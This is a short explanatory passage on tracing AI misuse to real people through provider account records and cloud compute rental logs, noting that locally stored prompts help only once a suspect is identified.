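In the Maine case, investigators could ask OpenAI whose account a prompt came from. Nobody can search millions of private computers for a matching prompt, so a record stored on one helps only after something else has led the police to a suspect. A careful offender can also delete that record.

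Someone who rents chips to run an open-weight model leaves a partial trail in the cloud provider's records. Heim and colleagues argue that these records can help link AI activity to real people after an incident. For example, an investigator might learn that a suspect rented 16 chips the weekend before an attack, which would support a case built on other evidence.
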